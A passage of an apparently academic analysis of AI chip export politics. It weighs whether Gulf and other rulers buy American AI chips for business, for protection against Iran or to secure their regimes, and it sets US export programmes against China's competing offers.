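Business is one reason Gulf rulers want American AI chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain, the Saudi state-owned AI company, agreed with Nvidia in October to add 84 megawatts of computing capacity, including 50 for an unnamed American customer. Two-thirds of Qatar's chips are also for data centres run by American operators. Chips that serve American customers earn money for the host country but don't help its rulers watch dissidents. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Emirates had sought the chips for years to make their economy less dependent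 on oil.

Foreign danger also gives the Emirates a reason to seek American protection. Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department's reasons for trusting the Emirates included decades of cooperation against Iran and the Emirates' "key role" during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. The department also mentioned trade and Emirati investment. The United States was thus rewarding the Emirates partly for its help in a war. Walt would expect a government under Iranian attack to move closer to the United States whether or not its ruler feared a coup.

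The case for regime protection rests mostly on who controls the companies and the money. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain. Income from data centres could help ruling families keep paying for public jobs and subsidies as oil loses value, and people who receive them have less reason to rebel. But a secure government would also want to replace oil income. The published terms contain no promise to protect the rulers from their own people, and the timing of the Emirati decision matches the war with Iran more closely than any known domestic threat.

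G42's dealings with China offer some evidence of what happens when a supplier demands a choice. Under American pressure, the company began replacing Chinese equipment in 2023, and its chief executive told the Financial Times that it could not work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. Abu Dhabi seems to have decided that access to the most advanced chips mattered more to G42 than keeping its Chinese suppliers. But the Emirates kept using Huawei for telephone networks and policing, so the choice covered business computing, where American companies had the better product, and not domestic security.

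The Gulf states also hedge between suppliers. According to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*, Humain will set aside at least 50 megawatts for the Canadian company Cohere and work with it on "sovereign" AI models, meaning models that a country can control itself. This makes Saudi Arabia less dependent on any one American AI developer. It protects the country much less from Washington if the models run on American chips, because both suppliers then depend on the same export licences.

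### American and Chinese offers elsewhere

Washington has begun to offer AI to many more governments. In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies to sell packages of hardware, data, models, security and applications. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a "menu", and that sellers will get faster export reviews and help finding federal finance. *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (IANS, 2026) points out that selection does not come with a contract, so it is too early to say which rulers will buy.

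The programme officially aims to promote both trade and alignment. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs it, wants to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should use the programme as economic statecraft, not just to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If most of the exports turn out to be ordinary deals, they will provide little evidence of whether rulers want American protection.

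The American AI Exports Program does not advertise protection against coups or protests, but a ruler could use some of its products for that. Software that summarises documents for a tax office can also summarise them for a secret police force. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* lists intended use among the security questions that officials consider when choosing packages, so they could reject some uses. They may worry more about chips reaching China than about a ruler spying on his opponents.

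China's offer is closer to what an insecure ruler wants at home. It includes police training, Safe City cameras and censorship systems, along with open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and promised to share Chinese technology with developing countries. But China's offer of advanced chips is much weaker. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. Bloomberg reported the next month that Huawei was offering possible buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand only a few thousand older chips.

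A ruler can therefore extend hybrid alignment to AI by combining American chips with Chinese help in domestic security. As long as he can do this, he does not need to accept one dominant protector. The November chip rule narrows his options slightly, because a data centre with American chips now needs a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, but it does not stop his police from buying Chinese cameras.

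The rule also covers companies from other countries under American arms embargoes, a list that has long included Myanmar, South Sudan and the Central African Republic. Rulers in these countries face some of the worst threats from coups and rebels. Omnibalancing therefore predicts that they would be among the most willing to accept a powerful AI patron, but under current policy Washington would be reluctant to sell them the chips.
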